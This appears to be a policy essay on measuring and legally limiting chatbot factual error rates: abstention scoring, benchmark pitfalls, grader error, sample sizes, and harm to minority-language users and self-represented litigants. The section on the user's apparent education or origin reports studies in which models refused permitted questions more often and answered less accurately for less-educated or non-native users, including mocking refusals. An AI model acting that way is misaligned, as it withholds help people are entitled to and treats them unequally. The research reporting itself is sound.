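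The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct overviews rose from 85 to 91 percent between October, when Google used Gemini 2, and February, after it had moved to Gemini 3. It also reports that, among correct overviews, the share that readers could not verify from the linked sources rose from 37 to 56 percent. The study does not show that one change caused the other, but a regulator that measured only correctness would have missed that correct answers had become harder to verify.

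### Scoring "I don't know"

Declining to answer is not an error, but it doesn't help the user. Most benchmarks score it no higher than a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues proved that under this kind of scoring, declining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI built, the company's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its grading guide might still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contained made-up information.

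The traditional remedy, familiar from school examinations, is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points the threshold is 75 percent. A model that is 80 percent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60 percent sure can expect 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain. Working backwards, a regulator that wants answers only above a confidence of t should set the penalty at t / (1 − t), which is 9 points for 90 percent and 99 points for 99 percent. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 75 percent as 2.)

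The size of the penalty can change which model comes out ahead. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. It takes off as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, so scores run from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, publishes results for current models, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed the two models in the table among the leaders in autumn 2026. The table shows their shares of right and wrong answers, calculated from the published scores, and their results under three penalties.

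| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | about 58.6 |
| Wrong | 22 | about 4.6 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | about 37 |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at declining questions it can't answer correctly. Someone preparing for a quiz might reasonably prefer Claude, while a pharmacy should prefer Gemini. The last row is a little unfair to both models, because neither was told about the 3-point penalty for errors, and either might have abstained more often if it had been.

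Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which a legislator could easily misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 percent. Claude Fable 5.1's comes to about 69 percent on the figures above, although it answered only 22 percent of the questions wrongly. A model that answered 98 of 100 questions correctly and two wrongly would have a rate of 100 percent. The rate is a good test of whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong, but a poor basis for a legal limit on errors.

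Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can guess in a quiz and abstain when errors have serious consequences. They tested the idea with a simple remedy for errors, in which a model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28 to 9 percent of questions, but its right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 percent. A developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the questions stated the scoring, the remedy improved the scores of all four models tested at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

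Developers can build the same incentive into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives a model partial reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. A legal limit on errors would give developers a reason to use such methods.

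Stated penalties are less useful for measuring how a model behaves in public use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a model may behave well in a test that announces the penalty and still guess freely in ordinary use. A deployer can partly reduce this difference by putting the required confidence in the model's standing instructions, and the regulator can then test the product with those instructions in place. Kalai and colleagues also consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm, since the harm depends on the question, the use and the user. That is true of a general benchmark, but much less so of a product that only answers questions about medicines.

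For legal purposes, it is safest to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as separate shares of all questions asked. Readers can use these shares to compute a score with any penalty, but they can't recover the shares from a single score.

### Fixed tests

Benchmarks are the easiest way to compare models, because every model faces the same questions and the answers are known in advance. They also show progress over time. When Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero and that the best scored 13. Artificial Analysis (2025) described the leading models as right only marginally more often than wrong. A year later, the company had removed the questions that had become too easy, and the top score on the revised test was 54.

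That revision also shows why a law should not name a benchmark and a score. Most models scored lower on the new version than on the old one, although the models had not changed. Under such a law, a company could fall out of compliance because the tester had replaced some questions.

Developers may also train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which could distort their models' scores. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), and the average difference was 0.2 points. Memorised answers therefore don't seem to have distorted this benchmark so far. Companies would have much more reason to train on the questions if a fine depended on the result.

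Errors in the answer key also make a measured error rate less certain. Google responded to the study of its overviews by saying that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own fact-checked selection of about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 3 points. That difference matters little when comparing a good model with a bad one, but it would matter a great deal if the legal limit on errors were 2 percent.

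Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests whether an answer, such as a summary, stays within a document supplied with the question, while SimpleQA tests whether a model answers factual questions correctly from memory. A good score on one is no evidence that a model is reliable at the task the other tests.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes persistent gaps in the evidence on responsible AI. It finds no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy or explainability. Factual reliability does have several public leaderboards, but their definitions differ so much that their percentages are not comparable.

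### Samples of real use

A developer can test its model on questions from real users. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tests the model on ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. The company checks whether the new model's answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. It reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

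OpenAI warns that these rates do not describe normal use, because it selected conversations in which models tend to go wrong. The test may also omit errors that deceive everyone, since users flag only the errors they notice. And because earlier models had failed on these questions, a new model could do better on them just by making its mistakes on others. The regulator needs a random sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how often the public receives a false answer. OpenAI came closer to this with GPT-5.2, which it tested on thousands of prompts that resembled real conversations, using an AI grader with access to the web.

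Published error rates can also change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent for the model, changed it to 2 percent within hours, and later changed it back. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of the company's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

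If the legal limit were 3 percent, a variation of a few percentage points, which is tolerable in an advertisement, would decide whether the company had broken the law. A rule therefore has to specify the version of the model, the tools it may use and how long it may reason, and these should match what customers get. OpenAI's announcement gave each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort, which may be better than what most people see.

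Test results also go out of date. Zhou points out that a supplier may release a new version of the model, or a deployer may update the documents the model searches, without any visible change in the product. Customers may then be using a different system from the one that passed the test.

### Field audits

Outsiders can test a product in the form the public receives it, without the company's help. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had people examine AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to Voronoi, a site for data graphics, the assistants misrepresented the news in 45 percent of cases across languages and regions. Human graders can recognise a distorted emphasis or a quotation out of context, which a comparison with an answer key would miss. But a summary can misrepresent a report without stating anything false, so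 the 45 percent is not a rate of false statements, and a regulator could not compare it with the 9 percent for Google's overviews.

Oumi's study was also a field audit, though AI models did most of the grading. The company used automated software to enter SimpleQA questions into Google's search page and capture each overview and the pages it cited. GPT-5 checked whether each overview contained the right answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence. The correctness figure covers only the question asked, so an overview that gave the right date alongside false details could still count as correct. Oumi also dropped queries whose cited passages it could not locate, so the remaining queries may not be typical.

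News reports turned the result into a count of errors. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) repeats the Times's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than five trillion searches a year, but cautions that the figures are hard to pin down. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a tenth of that is 57 million. The calculation makes the unlikely assumptions that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions, which their designers chose to be challenging. The study also didn't compare the overviews with ordinary search results, as The Decoder notes, so it can't show whether people would have been better informed without the overviews.

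No single method covers everything, but a regulator could use several in sequence. It could screen models with a fixed test before release, estimate the error rate in use from a random sample of real questions, and run occasional field audits to check whether the company's figures match what the public sees.

International standards bodies are working on common methods for evaluating systems that process language. Genorma's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 23282* describes a draft standard that defines metrics for the quality of a system's results and gives guidance on choosing, applying and interpreting them. The draft also sets requirements for how testers implement each metric and for the technical resources they use. In September 2025 the catalogue still listed the European version as an early-stage project, approved in November 2023. The draft's scope covers evaluation methods and mentions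 no maximum error rate. A law could refer to the finished standard for how to test, but lawmakers would still have to set the limit.

### How many answers to check

A small sample with no errors proves little. If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen answers contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the tester needs a sample so large that a model with a rate of exactly 1 percent would get through it without a mistake less than one time in twenty. That means

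0.99ⁿ < 0.05

which first holds when n is 299. For a limit of 0.1 percent, the same calculation gives 2,995. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the limit, so about 300 answers for 1 percent and about 3,000 for 0.1 percent. The pharmacy's limit of 1 wrong dose in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

These numbers assume that the grader finds no errors. If the grader finds one, the tester needs about 470 answers, not 300, to support the same conclusion about a 1 percent limit. Good models also often fail a small test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would give 299 answers without an error only about 22 percent of the time. A larger sample that allows a few errors is fairer to the company and just as strict.

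The answers tested must also be a random sample of all the answers the limit covers. Testing 300 questions about ten common painkillers reveals little about the error rate for the pharmacy's other medicines. If the regulator wants separate assurance for infants' doses, or for customers who write in another language, it needs about 300 answers for each group.

Whether it is practical to check thousands of claims depends on the kind of claim. Software can compare 30,000 doses with a database of drug labels overnight. Postgraduates working for Fan and colleagues checked about 120 research claims in ten hours. At that rate, 3,000 claims would have taken them about 250 hours.

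### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Large samples usually require an automated grader, which makes mistakes of its own. Suppose a model's true error rate is 2 percent. The grader catches 90 percent of the errors, but wrongly flags 3 percent of the correct answers. The measured rate is then

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.018 + 0.0294 = 0.0474

or about 4.7 percent, more than twice the true rate. Most of the flagged answers are correct, because correct answers are so much more numerous that even a small share of them exceeds the real errors.

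If the tester knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can work back to the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.0174 / 0.87 = 0.02, as it should.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the figures put into it. If the tester believed that the grader wrongly flagged 4 percent of correct answers, the formula would give a true error rate of about 0.9 percent. If the tester believed the figure was 2 percent, the formula would give about 3.1 percent. An uncertainty of one percentage point either way about the grader could therefore put a company on either side of a 2 percent limit. To estimate a false-flag rate of about 3 percent to within one point, people would have to check roughly 1,100 correct answers by hand.

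Few published studies come near that. Oumi says its claim checker gave no false positives in a sample of 25 accurate overviews that a person reviewed. If each overview counts as a single test, a checker with an 11 percent false positive rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing none in that sample. The study's broad finding that many overviews contain claims their sources don't support would hold despite an error of that size, but the error would be too large to justify a fine that depended on a couple of percentage points.

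The regulator can avoid much of the problem by having people review every answer that the grader flags. Suppose 10,000 answers contain 200 errors, a true error rate of 2 percent, and the grader catches 90 percent of them. It flags 180 errors along with 294 correct answers. People then check 474 answers instead of 10,000 and confirm the 180 errors, which the tester divides by 0.9 to get 200. False flags no longer affect the result, but it still depends on the catch rate, so people also need to check some of the answers that the grader passed.

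This second look is essential when the error limit is very low. If only 1 dose in 10,000 is wrong, a grader with a 3 percent false-flag rate will flag about 300 correct answers for every real error, and the raw error rate will be about 3 percent whether the chatbot is excellent or merely good.

### Claims that can support a legal limit

A regulator can measure an error rate well enough to enforce a limit when a single recognised reference settles each answer. This is true of doses on a label, the wording of a statute, official fees and whether a cited court case exists. Such claims are quick to check, two graders will nearly always agree, and a company that disputes a result can consult the same reference. A limit of 1 percent is practical with a few hundred answers, and much lower limits are practical where software can compare answers with the reference and people review what it flags.

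It is harder to determine whether a source supports a claim. Fan and colleagues' two graders disagreed about this in nearly 8 percent of cases. A limit of 2 percent would be far below that rate of disagreement, so a company could contest almost every adverse finding. A regulator could still act against a product in which a third of the claims lack support, particularly if two people grade each claim and a third person resolves their disagreements.

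Error rates on general-knowledge questions are useful for comparing models but make a weak legal threshold, because they depend heavily on which questions the tester chooses. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5 percent of a deliberately hard set of questions, and nobody can infer from this how often it misinforms an ordinary user. Requiring companies to publish such figures under a common method makes more sense than fining them for exceeding a set error rate.

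Graders do not yet agree well enough on what counts as an error in answers to disputed questions, one-sided summaries and oversimplified explanations. Compliance with a numerical limit on such errors would depend mostly on the graders' views, so any rule would have to govern how companies prepare and review these answers.

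## Finding out who is harmed by the errors

A pharmacy chatbot with an error rate of 2 percent could be misstating the pharmacy's opening hours or the doses for infants. To tell these cases apart, a regulator has to find out which questions the chatbot answers incorrectly, who asks them and whether those people would notice the errors.

### From an error rate to an amount of harm

For any one kind of question, the expected harm is

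questions asked × error rate × share of errors that go unnoticed × damage per unnoticed error

The table applies this to two kinds of question that one chatbot might answer in a year. All the figures are invented.

| | Opening hours | Infants' doses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors that go unnoticed | 90% | 80% |
| Damage per unnoticed error | $5 | $50,000 |
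| Expected harm | $9,000 | $200,000 |

Dose questions make up about 1 percent of the total, and the chatbot gets them wrong a quarter as often as the others, but they account for more than 95 percent of the harm. If the chatbot made twice as many dose errors, its average error rate would rise only from 1.985 to 1.990 percent, while the expected harm would nearly double.

Averages also mislead when the people who receive more errors are less likely to notice them. Suppose half the users get wrong answers 1 percent of the time and miss 20 percent of them, while the other half get wrong answers 3 percent of the time and miss 80 percent. Unnoticed errors make up 0.2 percent of answers for the first half and 2.4 percent for the second, or 1.3 percent overall. A regulator that averaged the error rates and the miss rates separately would multiply 2 percent by 50 percent and get 1 percent, which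 is too low by almost a quarter.

It is hard to measure how many errors users miss, but a model's wording does little to help users notice them. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models. Of the wrong answers, 75.3 percent contained no expression of doubt. Answers with a hedge such as "I think" were wrong 64 percent of the time, but 40 percent of answers without one were wrong too. The questions were hard and the models ran with little or no reasoning, so these error rates do not describe ordinary use.

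Laypeople may also miss differences that are obvious to an expert. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated several commercial models' answers to patients' questions and found clear differences in accuracy and potential harm. Ten laypeople gave all the models similarly favourable ratings. The groups were tiny and the laypeople mostly young, but the result is a reason not to use customer satisfaction as a measure of accuracy.

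### Harm to people who never asked

Some errors hurt someone other than the user. A wrong answer to a parent's question about a dose can harm the infant who takes it. If a model's answer to an employer wrongly attributes a criminal record to a job applicant, she may lose the job without learning why. The employer, who saw nothing odd in the answer, has no reason to report it.

A random sample of users' questions will rarely reveal this harm. If only three people a year ask a chatbot about the applicant, their questions will almost certainly not be in the sample, even if one of the three is deciding whether to hire her. A regulator could instead sample people who consent, ask the model about each of them, and check the answers against records. The sample should include people with little public information about them, since models tend to make more errors on obscure subjects. This would show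 how often a model misdescribes people, but not what compensation they can claim.

Professional users can pass errors on to others too. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that when a lawyer cites a case that a model invented, the client may suffer in a matter as serious as a criminal prosecution or the loss of parental rights. The opposing lawyers waste time looking for the case, and the court has to police the error and keep it out of its own opinions.

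### Language and dialect

People who don't write in English have generally received less accurate answers, but the difference now depends heavily on the task. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on three sets of questions. They estimated how much of a model's accuracy in a source language, usually English, carries over to other languages, where a score of 1 means all of it. The median score rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on a broader test of knowledge and reasoning.

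They found no such progress on ECLeKTic, a test of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. The model has to answer in other languages without searching the web. Across all models, the score was 0.79 when the two languages shared a script and 0.62 when they did not. Bajpai and colleagues think this matters less in practice, because search is easily available.

However, search may work less well in the same languages. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests fact-checking in English and ten African languages. Its health questions use the same documents and claims in every language, so the comparison is fair. Retrieval systems had to find the sentences in a document that supported or refuted a claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.72 and 0.79 in English but averaged only 0.34 to 0.41 in the African languages. These were research systems, and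 commercial search engines may do better.

The gap was smaller when a model only had to judge the evidence. Azime and colleagues trained an open model to decide whether a document supported a health claim. Given the relevant sentences, the model was right 65 percent of the time in English and 60 percent on average in the African languages.

The gap can also be close to zero. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared four leading models of 2025 on 433 engineering questions in English and Persian. The differences ranged from 0.2 points in favour of Persian to 2.5 points in favour of English, and were not statistically significant. However, engineering exams mostly test reasoning, and Persian has far more text online than Wolof or Oromo. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore concentrate on local facts in languages with little written material,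 rather than assume that every language other than English has a problem.

The regulator should also check the grader's accuracy in each language. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found more errors in Danish and Icelandic than in English and German, but warns that its automated detector may wrongly flag more correct text in the smaller languages. Suppose the true error rate is 2 percent in both English and Icelandic, and the grader catches 90 percent of errors in each. If it wrongly flags 3 percent of correct answers in English and 8 percent in Icelandic, the regulator will measure error rates of 4.7 percent in English and 9.6 percent in Icelandic, even though the true rates are equal.

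Accuracy can also differ between dialects of the same language. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested older and mostly small models on questions that they had answered correctly in standard American English. When the questions were in Singaporean or African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on one test and 7 to 20 on another. Those figures exaggerate the effect of dialect, because some of the original correct answers were lucky and any rewording would have lost a few of them. Accuracy still fell across the full set of questions, but by less. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) found lower accuracy in a less prestigious Arabic dialect than in a more prestigious one for almost all the models it tested, though the size of the gap varied a lot.

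### The user's apparent education or origin

A model may also answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and from a set of 1,000 science exam questions.

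On TruthfulQA, all three models tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no user biography. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both. The science results were more mixed, and GPT-4's small declines for less educated users were not significant. Country of origin made little difference for highly educated users of GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Claude did worse for users from Iran.

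Claude also refused to answer less educated, non-native speakers almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when the prompt included no biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users. In one refusal, Claude told a user that the question seemed beyond their life experience in a small village. A rule that counted only wrong answers would not count these refusals as failures, even though Claude gave the correct answer to other users.

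These results are dated because the models tested are from 2024 or earlier, although the paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026. The biographies were also caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way.

Later tests suggest that the problem shrank as models improved. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues added descriptions of the user to questions from five datasets in *Who's Asking?* (2025). Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on trivia fell from 88 to 60 percent when the description was unrelated to the question. In one case, a model declined to name a European river because the user was an orthodontist. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy barely changed on trivia but still fell from 53 to 44 percent on biomedical questions.

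Akpinar and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, a standing instruction telling the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. On SimpleQA, an unrelated description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22 percent of its original level without the instruction and by 0.3 percent with it. The instruction helped the older model much less, so a rule requiring it would have worked for one product and largely failed for another.

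Other studies measure changes in answers without showing that the answers became less accurate. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 changed more than half their answers in some applications based on the user's apparent ethnicity or gender. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that two small models refused more often when users said they were Black, but hardly ever refused when users wrote in dialect. Haq and Saldías measured how closely the answers resembled a Wikipedia passage, which is only a rough guide to accuracy.

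Medical advice is more concerning because irrelevant details can change what a patient does. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that models nearly matched physicians on the original patient descriptions, but clinically irrelevant changes in gender and tone affected the models more. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often.

A regulator that tests for unequal treatment with invented users can reach different conclusions depending on how it signals who those users are. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small models. They signalled that a user was Black or white through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. The changes in the models' answers were almost the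 same for Black and white users when the type of signal was the same (a correlation of 0.98), but less similar for users of the same race when the type of signal differed (0.66).

In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals of a user's race made the answers look more favourable to Black users, and others made them look less favourable. A company could therefore pass or fail depending on which signals the tester chose. Testing with real people from each group avoids this problem, but it costs more and requires their consent.

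### What people achieve with an accurate model

A model that can produce the right answer may still not help someone who doesn't know what to tell it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Bean and colleagues at Oxford with 1,298 members of the public, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Given the written scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant medical condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than a control group without AI.

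A regulator that tested only the models would have recorded a failure rate of about 5 percent, but people using them failed more than 65 percent of the time. Not all those failures were factual errors by the model, because users may have left out a symptom or ignored good advice. A limit on the model's errors would not have solved either problem.

These models are from 2024, and their successors may be better at drawing out details a patient has not mentioned. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models on judging how urgently a patient needs care. Rewriting the cases in a patient's own style, without removing any information, lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points. This comparison did not test conversation, so it does not overturn the Oxford result, but it does suggest that awkward phrasing matters less than missing information.

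Sadi and colleagues directly tested the effect of missing information by removing the key detail from each question. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became a question about "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, the error rate rose from 39 to 52 percent, and they hedged their wrong answers about as often as before.

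Doctors ask for missing information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A test of a medical chatbot should therefore begin with an incomplete complaint and check whether the model asks for the rest. It should also include some trials with members of the public, because a script can't reproduce all the ways people misunderstand an answer.

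### Self-represented litigants

The clearest records of harm to people who cannot easily check an answer come from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains a database of decisions in cases where someone relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation to a case that does not exist. According to Vaquill, an AI vendor, the database listed 2,184 cases in October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

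When Pfefferkorn analysed the American entries in October 2025, 160 involved people representing themselves and 114 involved lawyers or paralegals. Half of the firms in the second group were solo practices, and another 40 percent had between two and 25 lawyers. Most American law firms are small, so these figures do not prove that small firms make more mistakes, but their lawyers often have less time and support for checking.

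Self-represented litigants were still the majority in early 2026, with 30 of the 50 entries from several countries that Charlotin's database dates to 13 to 26 January. About half of the 30 received a warning. One in Texas faced a recommendation that the court dismiss her case permanently. An Indian entry from the same fortnight attributes four invented cases to a judge, whose mistake could affect both sides.

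The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many litigants used AI without a problem, and it leaves out invented cases that the court never noticed. Self-represented people may appear more often because more of them use chatbots, because they check less, or both. The reason matters less for deciding whom to protect than the fact that many of these people can't afford a lawyer who would catch the mistake.

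### A minority hidden in the average

Suppose a chatbot has an error rate of 1.5 percent for the 95 percent of its users who write in English, and 11.5 percent for the other 5 percent, who write in another language. If both groups ask equally often, its average is

0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 11.5 = 1.425 + 0.575 = 2 percent

The chatbot would meet a 2 percent limit, although the minority receives more than a quarter of all the errors.

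A larger random sample is an inefficient way to discover this. Among 1,000 randomly chosen answers, only about 50 would have gone to the minority. The usual 95 percent margin of error for that group is

1.96 × √(0.115 × 0.885 / 50) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percentage points either way. The regulator would learn only that the minority's error rate was probably somewhere between 3 and 20 percent. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,000 answers from the minority, and a random sample would have to contain 20,000 answers to include that many.

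Oversampling solves this by drawing more answers from the small group than its share of users would justify. The regulator could grade 1,000 answers from each group and calculate the average with weights of 95 and 5 percent. Without the weights, it would report an average of 6.5 percent, which would be unfair to the company. The main difficulty is finding graders who read the minority's language.

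Separating users by language is fairly easy because software can recognise the language of a question. Separating them by education or ethnicity is much harder because the company usually doesn't know these facts, and requiring it to collect them would create a privacy problem. A regulator could instead recruit volunteers to use the product and report their education and ethnicity to the tester, but not to the chatbot.

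### Separate limits and severity weights

A separate limit for each group stops a company from offsetting poor answers for one group with good answers for another. If every language had a limit of 3 percent, the chatbot in the example would fail despite its average of 2 percent. The limit should apply to the error rate itself, not to the gap between groups, because a limit on the gap can favour a worse model. In an example from Bajpai and colleagues, a very small model had a gap of 2.7 points between English and other languages, while a much larger model from the same family had a gap of 6.4. The larger model kept more of its English accuracy in other languages, but its gap was wider because its English accuracy was higher to begin with.

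Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a regulator tests 20 groups and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing a compliant product, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, assuming the tests are independent. The regulator can reduce this risk by choosing a few groups in advance and by using a new sample to retest any group that fails before it imposes a penalty.

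Grouping errors by type of question is often more useful than grouping them by person. In Sadi and colleagues' tests, the models got 57 percent of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34 percent of general ones. A pharmacy could have separate error limits for questions about infants' doses and questions about drug interactions, whoever asks them.

Severity weighting combines different errors into a single score. Suppose a regulator gives a harmless error 1 point and a dangerous one 100. In 10,000 answers, one chatbot makes 100 harmless errors and scores 100. Another makes 15 harmless errors and 5 dangerous ones, and scores 515. The second makes a fifth as many errors but does far more harm by this measure.

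The weights are open to dispute, because someone has to decide that one dangerous error is as bad as 100 harmless ones. The score is also unstable, since a few rare errors determine most of it. One more dangerous error in the sample would raise the second chatbot's score from 515 to 615. A legal limit would usually be simpler if it set a strict maximum for dangerous errors and a looser one for the rest. Weighted scores are better suited to comparing products or deciding which to inspect first.

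### Extra duties where users cannot check

When a group is too small to measure, or its members can't recognise a mistake, a regulator can require more from the deployer. It could require a pharmacy chatbot to ask for a child's age and weight before giving a dose, and then to show the passage from the label. It could require a legal tool for the public to confirm that each case it cites exists and to link to it. Charlotin has already built an automated checker for legal references, so this last requirement seems practical.

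Such duties slow the product down and don't guarantee a correct answer. A link proves that a case exists, but a litigant may still not notice that the AI has misdescribed it. These duties make most sense for deployers with a known audience. Applying them to every question put to a general-purpose model would annoy most users for little benefit, and people who get used to clicking past warnings may ignore the important ones.

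### Whether companies would stop serving some groups

A company that must meet a separate limit for each language may find it cheaper to drop a language than to improve its chatbot's answers in that language. If the chatbot in the earlier example stopped answering the minority, its average error rate would fall from 2 to 1.5 percent, and it would look safer by that measure. The people the rule was meant to protect would then have no service, or would have to ask in a language they know poorly.

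Sometimes that would still be the better result. A parent who might have used a wrong dose from a chatbot may phone a pharmacist if the chatbot gives none. In the Oxford experiment, people with AI did no better than people without it at identifying a medical condition, so withdrawing those models would have done them little harm on that measure. The objection is stronger where the alternative is poor. A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer might reasonably prefer a tool that is right nine times out of ten to no help, provided its citations are easy to check.

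Improvement can also take less work than companies expect. Azime and colleagues raised one open model's average accuracy in African languages from 34 percent, about what guessing would achieve, to 77 percent by including three worked examples in the prompt. Not every gap will close this easily, but a company should have to show that it has tried simple remedies before claiming it cannot serve a group.

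A regulator can make withdrawal less attractive by counting refusals separately for each group and investigating any sharp rise. It can also phase in the limits, starting with published error rates and applying penalties only after companies have had time to improve. Hospitals, courts and other public services should have to hand the question to a person when the chatbot cannot answer reliably in the user's language. Private developers usually have no duty to offer a language, so governments may have to pay for test questions and training data in the smallest languages if they want companies to keep offering them.

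## Writing and enforcing an outcome standard

An outcome standard contains a limit on errors and other clauses that determine whether a company can meet that limit without making its product more reliable. A regulator might write the following standard for a city's chatbot that answers residents' questions about benefits. The figures are illustrative.

| Choice | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Task covered | Answers about who can claim each benefit, how much it pays and when to apply |
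| Limit | No more than 2 percent of these answers may contradict the official rules in force that day |
| Minimum share answered | The chatbot must answer at least 85 percent of the questions that the rules settle |
| Test questions | The regulator bases them on residents' recent questions and uses each one once |
| Tester | The regulator assigns a laboratory, which uses the city's public website |
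| Retesting | Every quarter, and whenever the city changes the model |
| Penalty | A deadline for repairs, then suspension, with fines for repeated failure and for cheating |

### The task and the minimum share of answers

The task clause has to cover what residents use the chatbot for. If it covered only benefit amounts, the city could perfect those answers and neglect the ones about deadlines, even though missing a deadline may cost a family a month's rent.

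A limit on errors alone also ignores how often the chatbot helps. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes a similar problem with medicine containers. US regulators once required containers that children could not open, but adults struggled with them too. Some adults left their aspirin bottles open, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the containers. Similarly, residents may rely on a neighbour's guess if the chatbot refuses to answer most of their questions.

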